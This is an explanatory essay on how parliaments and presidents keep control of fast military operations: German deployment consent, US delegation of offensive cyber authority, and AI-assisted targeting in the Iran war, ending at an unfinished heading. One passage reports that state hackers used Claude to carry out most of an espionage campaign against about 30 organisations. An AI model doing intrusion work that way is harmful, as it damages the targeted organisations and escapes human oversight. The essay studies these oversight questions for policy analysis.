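In February 2011 an uprising in Libya was turning into civil war. On 24 February two German ministries decided to fly the staff of German companies out of Nafurah, a desert town near an oil field. The next evening the foreign minister telephoned the leaders of the Bundestag's parliamentary groups. On the afternoon of 26 February two transport aircraft landed with 20 soldiers, whose weapons included two machine guns, according to *Das Pegasusurteil* (2015) by the German armed forces association (DBwV). They picked up 132 people, 22 of them German, and flew them to Crete without firing a shot.

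The Greens asked the government to seek retroactive approval. The government refused, saying the flight was humanitarian, and the Greens went to court. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled against them in its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 23 September 2015*, but it also rejected most of the government's reasoning.

The court held that the consent rule covers every armed deployment abroad, including those Germany carries out alone. The operation doesn't have to resemble a war or have any particular military importance, and a humanitarian purpose doesn't exempt it. The Nafurah evacuation qualified because the soldiers were entering a civil war with orders to defend the evacuees by force. The pilots could turn back before they reached Libyan airspace. After that, the soldiers would have responded to an attack with force at once, and the government in Berlin could not have influenced their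 response.

Neither side disputed that the danger was imminent, so the government was entitled to act alone. The court explained that a deployment order given in these circumstances is as valid as one with prior approval. If the Bundestag later refuses consent, the soldiers must come home, but the refusal doesn't make what they have already done illegal. Judges decide for themselves whether the danger was imminent, without deferring to the government, based on the facts it knew at the time.

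The court held that the government doesn't have to ask for a vote if the operation is over before the Bundestag could possibly hold one, because there is nothing left to approve. It must instead promptly report what happened, its reasons and its legal grounds, normally in writing and to all members. Telephone calls to a few group leaders would not meet that standard, but the court didn't rule on the government's calls because the Greens hadn't complained about the quality of the information.

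### Operations that end before parliament can meet

In an emergency, the Bundestag can stop an operation only once it is able to vote. If that takes three days, as it did in December 2015, the Bundestag could stop a campaign as long as the 38-day opening phase of the Iran war with 35 days left, but a two-day operation would be over before the vote. As emergency operations get shorter, the Bundestag loses the chance to stop them and keeps only the right to a report. It can still question ministers, pass resolutions or even replace the chancellor afterward, but these steps can affect only later decisions.

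This supports the tempo argument, but only for real emergencies. A government that spends three weeks planning a strike has time to ask parliament, even if the strike lasts only an hour. The court insisted on full review because it saw a risk that the emergency power would become the normal way of deciding. A British prime minister who declares an emergency faces no such review.

Full review is slow, however. The court ruled on the Nafurah flight more than four and a half years after it took place, and on the flights over Turkey after about five years. The court can set rules for future governments, but a chancellor who cares only about the current crisis may not be very worried about a later ruling.

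#### Waiting for a vote on the Strait of Hormuz

In 2026 the German government wanted to help clear mines from the Strait of Hormuz, which involved no such emergency. On 15 June a spokesman was optimistic that a mandate could be ready by that Friday, when Iran and the United States planned to sign an agreement (ntv, *Bundesregierung hält Hormus-Mandat bis Freitag für möglich*, 2026). By 18 June about 140 soldiers had passed through the Suez Canal without a mandate (ntv, *Deutsche Marine ist für möglichen Hormus-Einsatz im Roten Meer*, 2026). The 2005 act doesn't treat preparations as a deployment, so the navy could make most of the journey while politicians were still debating the mandate.

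*Abgeordnete zögern mit Bundeswehr-Mandat in Straße von Hormus* (2026) reported that members of the governing coalition then resisted voting before the summer recess. By 22 June the government was also playing down the chances of a vote before the recess began in July, according to dpa-AFX's *Regierung dämpft Erwartung an Hormus-Mandat vor Sommerpause* (2026). The United States carried out new strikes that summer, and MOZ's *Straße von Hormus* reported that no Gulf mission was in sight, though the German minehunter *Fulda* and the support ship *Mosel* would not return home yet.

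The need for a vote gave hesitant Bundestag members a chance to slow the mission, a chance British MPs did not have over the bases. It is less clear that this kept Germany out, since the renewed fighting may have done that anyway. The German rule has a similar gap because it covers German forces and would not require a vote before the United States used its bases in Germany.

### Cyber operations, automatic air defence and allied commands

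Cyber operations fit the British convention as badly as they fit the War Powers Resolution, because the operators don't have to leave the country. The government could approve an attack in secret and never tell MPs. The convention already exempts special forces, and the briefing *Mind the Gap* argues that these forces would still escape scrutiny under a resolution or a statute. Cyber units probably would too. Miller's bill, for example, applies only to deployments outside the United Kingdom.

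The German test is based on involvement in armed conflict, so a soldier's location may matter less. A vote would probably be needed for an operation that disabled an enemy's air defences before a bombing raid, but probably not for one that only copied files. The court has not decided such a case. If it applied its usual reasoning, an attack that takes seconds to carry out but months to prepare would need consent in advance, because it would not be an emergency. The practical obstacle would be secrecy, since a public request to the Bundestag would warn the target.

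Automatic air defence is easier to reconcile with parliamentary control, at least when parliament has approved the mission. On 23 February 2024 the Bundestag approved German participation in Aspides, an EU mission to protect ships from the Houthis. Within four days the frigate *Hessen* had shot down two drones and fired by mistake at an American one. Nobody expected the Bundestag to judge those shots, because it had approved the mission and the crew had only minutes to apply their orders. In October 2024 the government asked to continue German participation with up to 350 soldiers (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Bundeswehreinsatz im Roten Meer*). The renewal gave members a chance to ask how the ships' weapons had performed.

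If the same ship had a system that fired without waiting for the crew, the Bundestag would have no less time to decide, but its mandate would matter more because no one on board would judge each shot. The Nafurah ruling supports this conclusion, since the court thought consent was necessary partly because an armed response would follow without any further decision in Berlin once the aircraft crossed into Libya. By that logic, parliament should approve an autonomous system before someone switches it on in a dangerous place.

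Germany can also take part in a NATO air defence mission without a parliamentary vote. The Bundestag approved Patriot missile batteries for Turkey in 2012, with the war in Syria close by, but Germany stationed the same type of battery in Poland in 2023 without a mandate. The difference depends on whether there is a concrete expectation of fighting, which could change within hours on NATO's eastern flank. The government could then use its emergency power, and the battery might finish firing before the Bundestag met. Britain would need no vote in either place, and its government would almost certainly call the shooting defensive.

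An allied command that acts within minutes raises the opposite worry, that national parliaments will delay the whole alliance. Germany supplies about a third of the crews for NATO's surveillance aircraft, so the fleet is short of crew if they have to leave. They left in March 2011, when NATO began operations over Libya, because Angela Merkel's government had decided to stay out of the campaign, without being forced to by the Bundestag.

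In answer to the allies, the court says parliament should decide early, because a vote before deployment is better for the alliance than a withdrawal halfway through. It also says the emergency power exists partly so that Germany can keep its commitments. Once the Bundestag has approved a mission, a NATO commander can give orders within the mandate without asking it again. Governments also add their own national restrictions. A British government can place forces under the same commander without a parliamentary vote.

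German governments can't avoid the need for parliamentary consent by integrating their forces more closely with those of allies. According to *Für eine Stärkung des Parlamentsbeteiligungsgesetzes*, by a commission of security experts in Hamburg, the court held in 2009 that the consent requirement is part of the constitutional core that European integration cannot remove. In 2015 another commission, led by the former defence minister Volker Rühe, proposed exempting most German staff in permanent NATO headquarters from the requirement. It also wanted the government to report each year on the shared capabilities that allies depend on, so that members of parliament would know the consequences of a refusal in advance. The governing parties introduced a bill based on the commission's report in 2016, but the Bundestag never passed it.

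Since 1968, Germany's Basic Law has had rules for an attack on the country that leaves only minutes to decide. The Bundestag normally declares a "state of defence" by a two-thirds majority, with the consent of the chamber that represents the states. If the Bundestag can't meet in time, a standing committee of 48 members from both chambers can make the declaration. If armed forces are already attacking and no one can make the declaration at once, the state of defence takes effect automatically from the moment the attack began.

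## Handing down authority for offensive cyber operations

In Britain and Germany, the dispute is about when parliament must approve an operation. American presidents have also had to decide which operations need presidential approval, and for cyber operations they have handed much of that authority to the Pentagon, partly for speed. An offensive cyber operation disrupts, damages or takes over someone else's computers, whereas cyber espionage mainly copies information. Once hackers are inside a network, the attack may take seconds, but getting inside can take months, and the target can lock them out at any time, sometimes just by installing an update.

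### Obama's approval process

Barack Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20), *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, in October 2012. It was secret until Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked it the following year. The directive required the president's specific approval for any operation "reasonably likely" to cause loss of life, significant damage to property, significant retaliation against the United States, or serious harm to its foreign policy or economy. The head of the department proposing the operation judged whether it met this test.

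Smaller operations needed coordination too. Planners had to consult other agencies, including the State and Justice Departments where appropriate. A White House working group took up unresolved policy questions and could pass disputes to cabinet members' deputies, then to the cabinet members. The government had to get consent from any country where it expected an operation to have effects. It could act without consent in self-defence, if the president had approved a military action that allowed this, or if he had made a specific exception.

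PPD-20 let the defense secretary respond to an imminent threat or ongoing attack without the president's prior approval if there was no time to get it. The response had to be non-lethal, no larger than necessary and unlikely to have significant consequences, and the secretary had to report it to the president as soon as feasible. This exception covered only defensive operations, so the complaints about delay mainly concerned offensive ones.

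CyberScoop reported that critics said the process delayed offensive operations unnecessarily, while defenders called it an important way to account for all of an attack's possible repercussions. The 2016 campaign against Islamic State's online propaganda illustrates both positions. Some of the group's files were on servers in countries far from the war, and the Washington Post later reported that US agencies had argued for weeks about whether to warn those governments. The delay frustrated the Pentagon, but an ally that discovers American hackers on servers in its territory may stop sharing intelligence, and military commanders aren't the best people to judge that risk.

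### What the 2018 memorandum delegated

Donald Trump rescinded PPD-20 in August 2018 and replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13). The text is still classified, so outsiders know it mainly from officials' remarks. Ney (2020), then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in *Some Considerations for Conducting Legal Reviews of U.S. Military Cyber Operations* that the memorandum allows the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defense secretary for time-sensitive military operations in cyberspace.

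The delegation covers only actions below the level of a "use of force" or of anything that would cause death, destruction or significant economic impacts, as Chesney (2020) explains in *The Pentagon’s General Counsel on the Law of Military Operations in Cyberspace*. To decide whether an operation is a use of force, Pentagon lawyers ask whether it causes injury or damage that would count as one if a missile or a mine had caused it. The delegation would probably cover knocking a propaganda site offline, but it would not cover blowing up a pipeline.

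The memorandum also changed who does the consulting. Lin (2022), in *President Biden's Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations*, cites a Joint Staff member as saying that whoever receives the authority can make coordination and approval decisions that the National Security Council would otherwise make. This probably saved more time than changing who signs the order, because consultation had been the slow part.

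Several details remain secret, including the full list of operations reserved for the president and how far down the chain of command the secretary can pass the authority. The government also has not said how it defines "time-sensitive". Chesney points out that if time sensitivity is a strict condition, the Pentagon has less freedom than some observers had assumed, but that Ney may have been describing only part of the framework.

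Officials said the change worked. In WorkScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded ‘operational success,’ Federal CISO says*, a White House cybersecurity official says the new framework is much quicker. In Roll Call's *House to Trump cough up cyberwarfare directive* (2019), other officials say that military cyber operations had grown significantly within a year. Neither statement is evidence that the additional operations achieved anything.

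#### Defend forward and persistent engagement

The military also changed its strategy in 2018, when US Cyber Command, which runs the armed forces' cyber operations, adopted "persistent engagement". Just Security's *The Defense Department's Measured Take on International Law in Cyberspace* places this strategy at the centre of the legal questions Ney addressed. It assumes that hostile states are always probing American networks, so US forces should be in constant contact with them instead of waiting for a major attack. The Pentagon's term "defend forward" means disrupting hostile activity at its source, including activity well short of armed conflict. A US team might search an ally's network for Russian malware at the ally's invitation, or break into a server abroad that hackers are using and shut it down.

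Constant contact produces more small decisions than any president could review. The demand for delegation therefore came partly from a choice of strategy. A policy of responding only to serious attacks would have required fewer approvals, however fast each operation was.

### What Congress allowed and what it has to be told

Congress has done more to regulate cyber operations than its record on war powers might suggest. Chesney argues in *The Domestic Legal Framework* that Congress has worked effectively with the executive branch for about a decade to build the law governing them, with little public notice.

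The defense act for fiscal year 2019, which Trump signed in August 2018, made two major changes. The first was to classify clandestine military cyber operations as "traditional military activities", which are exempt from the formal presidential finding that US law requires for "covert action". Lawyers had disagreed about which category these operations belonged to. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, either the president or the defense secretary can authorize them, and the secretary must brief the defense committees every quarter. The same provision affirms that the military can conduct cyber operations short of hostilities. Hostilities start the War Powers Resolution's clock, but the term is undefined.

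The second change applies to Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. If the "National Command Authority", a term for the president and the defense secretary, finds that one of these countries is conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign" of cyber attacks on the United States, it can authorize Cyber Command to take proportional action abroad to disrupt, defeat and deter the attacks. In 2022 Congress added a similar power that covers any foreign state attacking the government or critical infrastructure, but only the president can make the required finding.

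The main reporting duty dates from an act of December 2017. The defense secretary must notify the defense committees in writing within 48 hours of a "sensitive" military cyber operation. Under the current definition in the U.S. Code, an operation qualifies if it meets both of these conditions:

- It is meant to have an effect on a terrorist group, or on a country that the United States is not openly fighting.
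- It carries a medium or high risk of collateral effects, political retaliation, unintended detection or loss of intelligence, or the secretary decides that it should count.

The military makes most of these risk estimates itself, so Congress may never receive a 48-hour notice of an operation that planners wrongly rate as low-risk. Covert actions are exempt because they have their own reporting rules. The definition also largely excludes open warfare, so many cyber attacks on Iran in the first weeks of the 2026 war would not have required this notice. The requirement should have applied again in May, when Trump told Congress that hostilities had ended. A separate provision requires notice within 48 hours whenever the military uses an approved cyber capability as a weapon, in war or peace.

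Ali (2019), in *The Bloody Nose*, argues that the 48-hour rule adds no oversight of some operations that prepare for a conventional attack. Congress rewrote the rule's definition of covered operations in 2021, but it still includes only those intended to achieve a cyber effect. A unit that plants dormant software in an enemy's network could argue that it has not caused any effect yet.

#### The 17 months before Congress saw NSPM-13

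None of these laws gave Congress the text of the memorandum. In February 2019 the Democratic chairman and the senior Republican of the House Armed Services Committee, with two colleagues, asked the president for it, but the White House did not provide it. In July the House voted to demand it. Jim Langevin, who led the subcommittee on cyber defence, said he could not recall the executive branch withholding such a significant document from Congress, according to Roll Call's *House demands to see Trump's cyberwarfare directive* (2019).

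Lawmakers did not read the memorandum until early 2020, more than 17 months after it took effect, MeriTalk reported. Until then, Congress could receive notices about individual operations without knowing the limits that applied to them. The need for speed can't explain the delay, because showing a document to a committee does not slow down an operation. Once lawmakers had read the memorandum, Langevin said he was more confident that the necessary checks were in place, but he asked for measures of success beyond the number of operations.

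The defense act of December 2019, in which Congress also demanded the memorandum, requires the Pentagon to report any new delegation from the president within 15 days. The secretary also has 15 days to send the armed services committees each approved plan for using delegated authority, including a list of the countries where it may apply. An annual report must summarize every named operation. These duties bring Congress closer to reviewing the delegation itself, but still only after the president has made it.

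### Operations on the public record

Most of what the public knows about individual operations comes from press reports and officials' remarks.

| Date | Target | What US forces reportedly did | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | Islamic State's media network | Locked administrators out of accounts and deleted files | Slowed the group's publishing, though some material reappeared |
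| November 2018 | Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran online influence campaigns | Blocked its internet access around the US midterm elections | An outage of a day or so |
| June 2019 | Iran's Revolutionary Guards | Wiped a database used to plan attacks on shipping | Iran was still trying to recover data two months later, US officials said |
| Autumn 2020 | TrickBot, a criminal network of hijacked computers | Sent infected machines a command that cut them off from the network | Temporary disruption |
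| January 2026 | Venezuela | Supported the raid that captured President Nicolás Maduro | Trump suggested that American "expertise" had turned off the lights in Caracas |

The 2018 and 2019 operations, the standard examples of the new approach, are poor examples of delegation. Trump said in 2020 that he had launched the attack on the Internet Research Agency, and news reports said that he approved the Iranian operation himself. Leaders also seem to have had enough time in both cases, since the date of the midterm elections was known years ahead and officials had reportedly prepared the Iranian operation for weeks. That operation took place on 20 June 2019, the day Trump called off a retaliatory missile strike after Iran shot down an American drone. He used the cyber operation as a less violent alternative, so a fast weapon gave him another option.

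Delegated operations probably attract much less attention. General Paul Nakasone, then head of Cyber Command, told the Senate in March 2021 that his forces had carried out more than two dozen operations to counter foreign threats to the 2020 elections. The government has published almost nothing about what most of them did.

Officials spoke more openly about cyber operations once these were part of conventional attacks. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Cyber Command had supported both the June 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites and the Venezuelan raid. The White House published a new cyber strategy in March 2026, a week after the war with Iran began. Johnson's *New White House Cyber Strategy Calls for Aggressively Confronting Adversaries* reports that the strategy praised the cyber operators and tools used against Iran and Venezuela as "the best in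 the world". That praise is not evidence of what they achieved, or of how authority was delegated, because the president ordered the larger operations.

### The 2022 revision and changes since

The Biden administration began an interagency review of NSPM-13 in early 2022, according to CyberScoop's *Biden administration is studying whether to scale back Trump-era cyber authorities*. By May it had reached an agreement that gave the State Department more ability to monitor the Pentagon's cyber operations, CyberScoop reported in *State to gain more ability to monitor DOD cyber ops*.

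The main change, according to Lin, who relies on a Washington Post report, was that the Pentagon had to keep the State Department and the White House informed of its reasons for going ahead with an operation. Before the revision, it could override the State Department's objection without explaining why and without the White House knowing. The State Department was also expected to have more say over whether to warn third countries whose networks an operation would pass through, the same question that had delayed the 2016 campaign.

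Mike Gallagher, a Republican congressman who co-chaired a commission on cyber policy, objected that adversaries were moving extraordinarily fast and said in a statement published by WisPolitics, "No one can seriously believe more speed bumps help." This objection is reasonable against a new approval step during an attack, but weaker against the reported change, because having to explain a decision need not delay it much. Planners could also settle most questions about third countries during the months they spend gaining access.

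Trump's second administration has moved in the other direction. *Trump Admin Cyber Strategy Centers Private Sector in Offensive Cyber Operations* (Cooper, Chertoff and Pillay, 2026) reports that the administration obtained $1 billion for offensive operations while cutting about $1.2 billion from civilian cyber defence. ThreatBeat's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* cites four people familiar with the administration's plans, who said it would re-examine NSPM-13. In May 2026 a new counterterrorism strategy listed offensive cyber operations among the possible responses to groups that threaten US interests (Nextgov/FCW, *US lists offensive cyberattacks in counterterrorism strategy*, 2026).

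On 12 August 2026 Trump signed a memorandum that lets vetted private companies hack foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. SiliconANGLE's *Trump memo lets vetted US firms run offensive cyber operations abroad* (2026) explains that the companies can conduct surveillance and also disrupt or destroy a target's systems. The Justice and Homeland Security Departments run the program, not the military. The law firm Wiley's *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime* compares the program's review process to NSPM-13's and notes that a company needs the government's express written approval before any disruptive operation.

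The companies therefore carry out operations but don't decide on them, at least on paper. Clarke, Daskal and Kelleher (2026), in *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime*, say that key details still have to be worked out. Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) mentions a classified annex. Cooper and colleagues had warned in March that a company could misidentify an attacker, harm an innocent third party or provoke a foreign government. An official who approves an operation in writing can't correct such a mistake while it is happening unless someone is watching the company's work.

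#### AI agents

AI agents, which choose and carry out their own steps towards a goal, could let a single approval cover much more activity. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations. The model did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work, and people made decisions at only a handful of points in each intrusion. The same month, Forbes reported that Cyber Command had given a contract to Twenty, an American startup developing AI tools to attack many targets at once.

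The Chinese campaign was espionage, and a contract does not show how US forces use the tools. But both suggest a problem for a system like NSPM-13, in which authority depends on an operation's expected effects. A commander can estimate those effects fairly well if a team has studied one network for months. The estimate is less reliable if an agent chooses its own route through hundreds of networks, one of which turns out midway to belong to a hospital. Requiring the agent to stop and request approval before it changes anything on an unfamiliar system would preserve the limit on the commander's authority, but it would slow the operation somewhat.

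### Did delegation cause escalation?

None of the publicly known operations since 2018 led to a war. In a 2022 article, the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider played down the risk of escalation and argued that norms against it were beginning to take hold. Lin disagreed with much of her argument, but both wanted the government to say clearly what the Pentagon could do on its own authority. A survey experiment Schneider ran with Sarah Kreps gives her view some support. Americans in the study were less willing to retaliate with force for a cyber attack than for a conventional attack that did the same damage.

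The public record is a weak test of whether delegation is safe. The government conceals most operations, and a state that suffers an attack may conceal both the damage and its response. Retaliation could also come months later against a different target, and outsiders would be unable to connect the two. If NSPM-13 works as officials describe it, the operations most likely to cause escalation were never delegated and still went to the president. The absence of a known disaster is therefore mildly reassuring about small operations, but it provides almost no evidence about what would happen if commanders could approve large ones.

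### Limits, reports and political control

A president who delegates under NSPM-13 no longer shapes or refuses each operation, so he gives up political control of individual operations in the sense used here. He keeps control over the kinds of operation the military can conduct, as long as he understands the limits, learns how commanders use them and can take the authority back. The 2022 revision suggests that a president can keep this control, since a new president reviewed the delegation and tightened it. In Feaver's terms, civilians monitored less before operations and relied more on monitoring afterwards.

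That kind of control depends on honest reporting, which presidents may not always have received. In June 2019 the New York Times reported that the United States had placed malware in Russia's power grid. Two officials told the paper they believed Trump had not been briefed in any detail. Others said officials were reluctant to tell him about operations against Russia in case he cancelled them or mentioned them to foreign officials. Trump said the story was untrue. If it was accurate, he lost control of the operation because officials withheld information, although they had plenty of time to tell him. The Pentagon's ability to override diplomats without the White House knowing was a similar weakness.

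The case for delegation is much weaker for lethal force. Lin notes that an attacker can often control how much damage a cyber weapon does, even keeping it barely noticeable, and therefore sees little sense in asking the president to approve most cyber operations. A government can restore a wiped database from a backup and pretend that nothing happened, but it can't undo a missile strike that kills its soldiers or pretend it didn't happen. NSPM-13 reflects this difference, because its known limits exclude operations that would cause death or destruction.

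Damage from a cyber operation can spread further than anyone intended. Russia's NotPetya malware, aimed at Ukraine in 2017, spread to companies around the world and did billions of dollars of damage. Lin would require the president's explicit approval for any operation that could reasonably be expected to affect an adversary's nuclear command system, because a rival that loses contact with its missiles might think a nuclear attack has begun. The Pentagon exempts cyber weapons from the senior review it requires for some autonomous weapons, so the limits set when authority is delegated matter more.

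## Political control of targeting when strikes number in the thousands

Delegation is harder to accept when operations kill people, but no leader can choose every target in a large air war. Leaders can approve each target themselves, which lets them refuse a particular strike, or they can approve rules on which kinds of target are allowed and let commanders choose within them. As with cyber operations, a leader who approves only the rules controls the kinds of strike but not each individual strike.

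### Target approval over Vietnam and Kosovo

From 1965 to 1968 the United States bombed North Vietnam in a campaign called Rolling Thunder. Lyndon Johnson chose many of its fixed targets at Tuesday lunches with his secretaries of state and defense, his national security adviser and a few others. Proposals from commanders in the Pacific first passed through the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Pentagon's civilian staff and the State Department, so a target could wait for weeks. The historian Henry Graff, who interviewed the participants, wrote that they weighed military advantage, the risk to pilots, the danger of drawing in another country, and likely civilian deaths. The lunches also covered other business, so each target probably got a few minutes.

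Lyndon Johnson is the standard example of a president who picked targets himself, but even he controlled most of the bombing of North Vietnam through rules. In August 1967 Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, told senators that the Joint Chiefs had recommended 359 fixed targets and that the administration had authorized strikes on 302 of them, only about one every three days since the campaign began. Most of the missions were armed reconnaissance, in which pilots attacked trucks, boats and trains that they found inside approved zones.

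Admiral Ulysses S. Grant Sharp, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, argued in *Strategy for Defeat* (1978) that civilian restrictions had wasted American air power. No military officer regularly attended Johnson's targeting lunches until late 1967. Johnson's defenders reply that he had good reason to fear Chinese intervention, which had happened in Korea in 1950. Eliot Cohen, whose *Supreme Command* praises leaders who probe their generals, instead faults Johnson and McNamara for not pressing the military hard enough on whether the strategy could work. If Cohen is right, the lunches gave Johnson some control over the risk of a wider war but little over the outcome in Vietnam.

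NATO used both methods in its 78-day air war over Kosovo in 1999. The alliance's council, which then represented 19 governments, approved the campaign in phases that allowed wider sets of targets. The larger allies also reviewed individual targets that were politically sensitive, especially in Belgrade, the Yugoslav capital. Bill Clinton reviewed some himself, and Jacques Chirac, the French president, publicly took credit for sparing Belgrade's bridges. The list of fixed targets grew from 169 at the start to more than 970 by the end, according to Benjamin Lambeth's history for RAND, *NATO's Air War for Kosovo* (2001). Approval could take days. Lieutenant General Michael Short, who ran the air campaign, later complained to the Senate that he had wanted to hit the leadership in Belgrade from the first night but allied politics had prevented it.

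Slow review didn't prevent the worst diplomatic disaster of the campaign. On 7 May an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, the CIA director, told Congress that the agency had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency and had got the location wrong. Staff at the US European Command and the Joint Staff checked the target, but their databases still had the embassy at its old address. China didn't accept this explanation. If it is correct, several layers of review failed because they all relied on the same bad data.

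### More than 13,000 targets in 38 days

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports an 8 April White House count that put the total for the first 38 days at more than 13,000.

The first figure works out to one target every 86 seconds. The second is about 342 a day, or roughly one every four minutes. The pace fell over time. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, gave a total of more than 5,500 on 11 March. That is about 460 a day up to then and about 290 a day afterwards.

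| Campaign | Targets | Days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Vietnam, March 1965 to August 1967 | 302 fixed targets authorized | About 900 | 0.3 |
| Yugoslavia, 1999 | More than 970 fixed targets listed | 78 | About 12 |
| Iran, first day | More than 1,000 struck | 1 | More than 1,000 |
| Iran, first 38 days | More than 13,000 struck | 38 | About 342 |

The comparison is rough, because the two older counts leave out moving targets and militaries count targets differently. But no plausible correction would eliminate a difference this large. A president who spent five minutes on each of the 13,000 targets would have needed 45 days without sleep, a week longer than the campaign. Leaders therefore can't have reviewed each target during the fighting.

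Political leaders could have reviewed many of the targets beforehand. Militaries distinguish deliberate targets, which planners prepare in advance, from dynamic targets, which forces find during the fighting. In Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026), former military leaders describe a list of deliberate targets that the United States has built up over decades. Military lawyers scrutinize the list, and reviewers normally check the targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Reviewing the first day's 1,000 targets at five minutes each would take about 83 hours, or two weeks at six hours a day. A defense secretary could do that before a war, although it would be an unusual way to spend the time.

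Leaders cannot individually review a strike on a missile launcher that appears on a road and will be gone in ten minutes. They can only set rules in advance for such targets. Albergotti reports that the military also mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. The argument that operations outpace deliberation is therefore much stronger for targets that forces find during the fighting than for prepared targets, where the time available for review depends mainly on when leaders choose to start the strikes.

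Leaders can also decide which categories of target to attack, however fast the strikes come. The White House count included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 targets in Iran's industrial base. Whether to bomb a country's industry is a political question that a cabinet can settle before the strikes begin.

### What Maven does and where people decide

The Maven Smart System is the software through which US forces did much of this work. It grew out of Project Maven, and the technology company Palantir builds it. CSIS pieced together how it works from public demonstrations, interviews and unpublished Palantir documents. In a typical case:

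1. The system collects data from satellites, drones, radar, intercepted signals and documents. The US command for the Middle East was feeding it 179 sources in 2024.
2. Computer-vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target.
3. An analyst checks whether the label is right.
4. A user selects a target on a map that also displays friendly forces and civilian populations.
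5. The software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it by time, distance and fuel.
6. The user picks one and orders the strike.
7. Sensors record the result, and the user reviews the damage.

People make the decisions at steps 3, 4 and 6. This sequence applies to targets that the software detects, but a prepared target may enter the system from an existing database and so may skip step 3. Language models, including Anthropic's Claude, let users query the data in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

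Most of the time saved seems to come from work that involved no judgment. Staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine separate systems. Drew Cukor, the first director of Project Maven, said staff spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If software did all the gathering, each person could handle about 33 times as many targets and still think about each one for as long as before.

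In exercises in 2023 and 2024, however, a US Army corps used Maven to match the best targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000, or about 100 times the output per person. Taken literally, the two figures imply that each target got about a third as much human analysis as before. Neither figure is precise enough for this to be more than a warning, and the software now does some of the analysis. CSIS also states that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but the exercise measured output rather than judgment.

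### Does human approval become routine?

Cooper said in March, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." He also said that AI tools can cut processes that took hours or days to seconds. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, by researchers at RUSI, says that the degree of human oversight in Iran remains unclear.

In *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) argue that operators increasingly approve the software's output instead of examining the intelligence behind it. They think the delays engineers call friction are useful because people use them to doubt and verify. Klare reports that Nilza Amaral of Chatham House fears approval could become "a mere formality". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven, also sees a risk that militaries will cut critical human review short.

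Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, or to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated both errors in a 1999 experiment with students in a simple flight simulator. When an automated aid failed to flag an event, students who had the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only their instruments. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though their instruments showed it was wrong.

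Students are not trained targeteers. In a larger test published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft, with or without advice from a person or an AI. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more, which suggests that training helps. In a later experiment, Skitka and her colleagues found that having to answer for their accuracy also led people to make fewer of these errors. These experiments establish that automation bias exists. A faster pace seems likely to make it worse, but the experiments don't show this because they did not vary how much time people had.

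The most direct wartime evidence comes from Gaza. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers had spent about 20 seconds on each person marked as a militant by an AI system called Lavender, mainly to check that the target was male. Israel's military disputed the account and said that analysts examine each target independently. If the report is accurate, human approval in that campaign was close to a formality.

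No comparable figure exists for Iran. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that Grok, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, generated 2,000 of about 5,000 targets that US forces struck in 96 hours. That total is hard to reconcile with Cooper's count of 5,500 on 11 March, unless the campaign slowed sharply after its fourth day. They also cite a Pentagon ambition to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. A single reviewer could not keep up with that rate and still spend five seconds on each target, the minimum that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes. A hundred reviewers would have six minutes per target, so the time for each review depends as much on the number of staff as on the speed of the software.

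Agreeing with the machine does more damage when it is often wrong. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from a 2024 report showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. These figures are old, and Maven has improved a great deal since.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February, about an hour after the bombing began, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guards compound and had once been part of it. Just Security identifies the missiles as Tomahawk cruise missiles, which only the United States is known to have used in the war.

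Accounts of the death toll from the Iran school strike differ. Woodcock and Dorsey give at least 157 dead, including 120 schoolchildren. Iranian officials say more than 175 children and teachers died (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Iranian state media reported 182 dead, 168 of them children. A preliminary US military inquiry found that American forces were likely responsible. Donald Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us."

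The reported cause was outdated data. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites a New York Times report that US officers created the coordinates using information from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which still treated the building as part of the base. Public satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and the school had its own website. Senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that an analyst had reportedly questioned the target as early as 2019, but that the military had kept revalidating it.

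#### Whether AI was to blame

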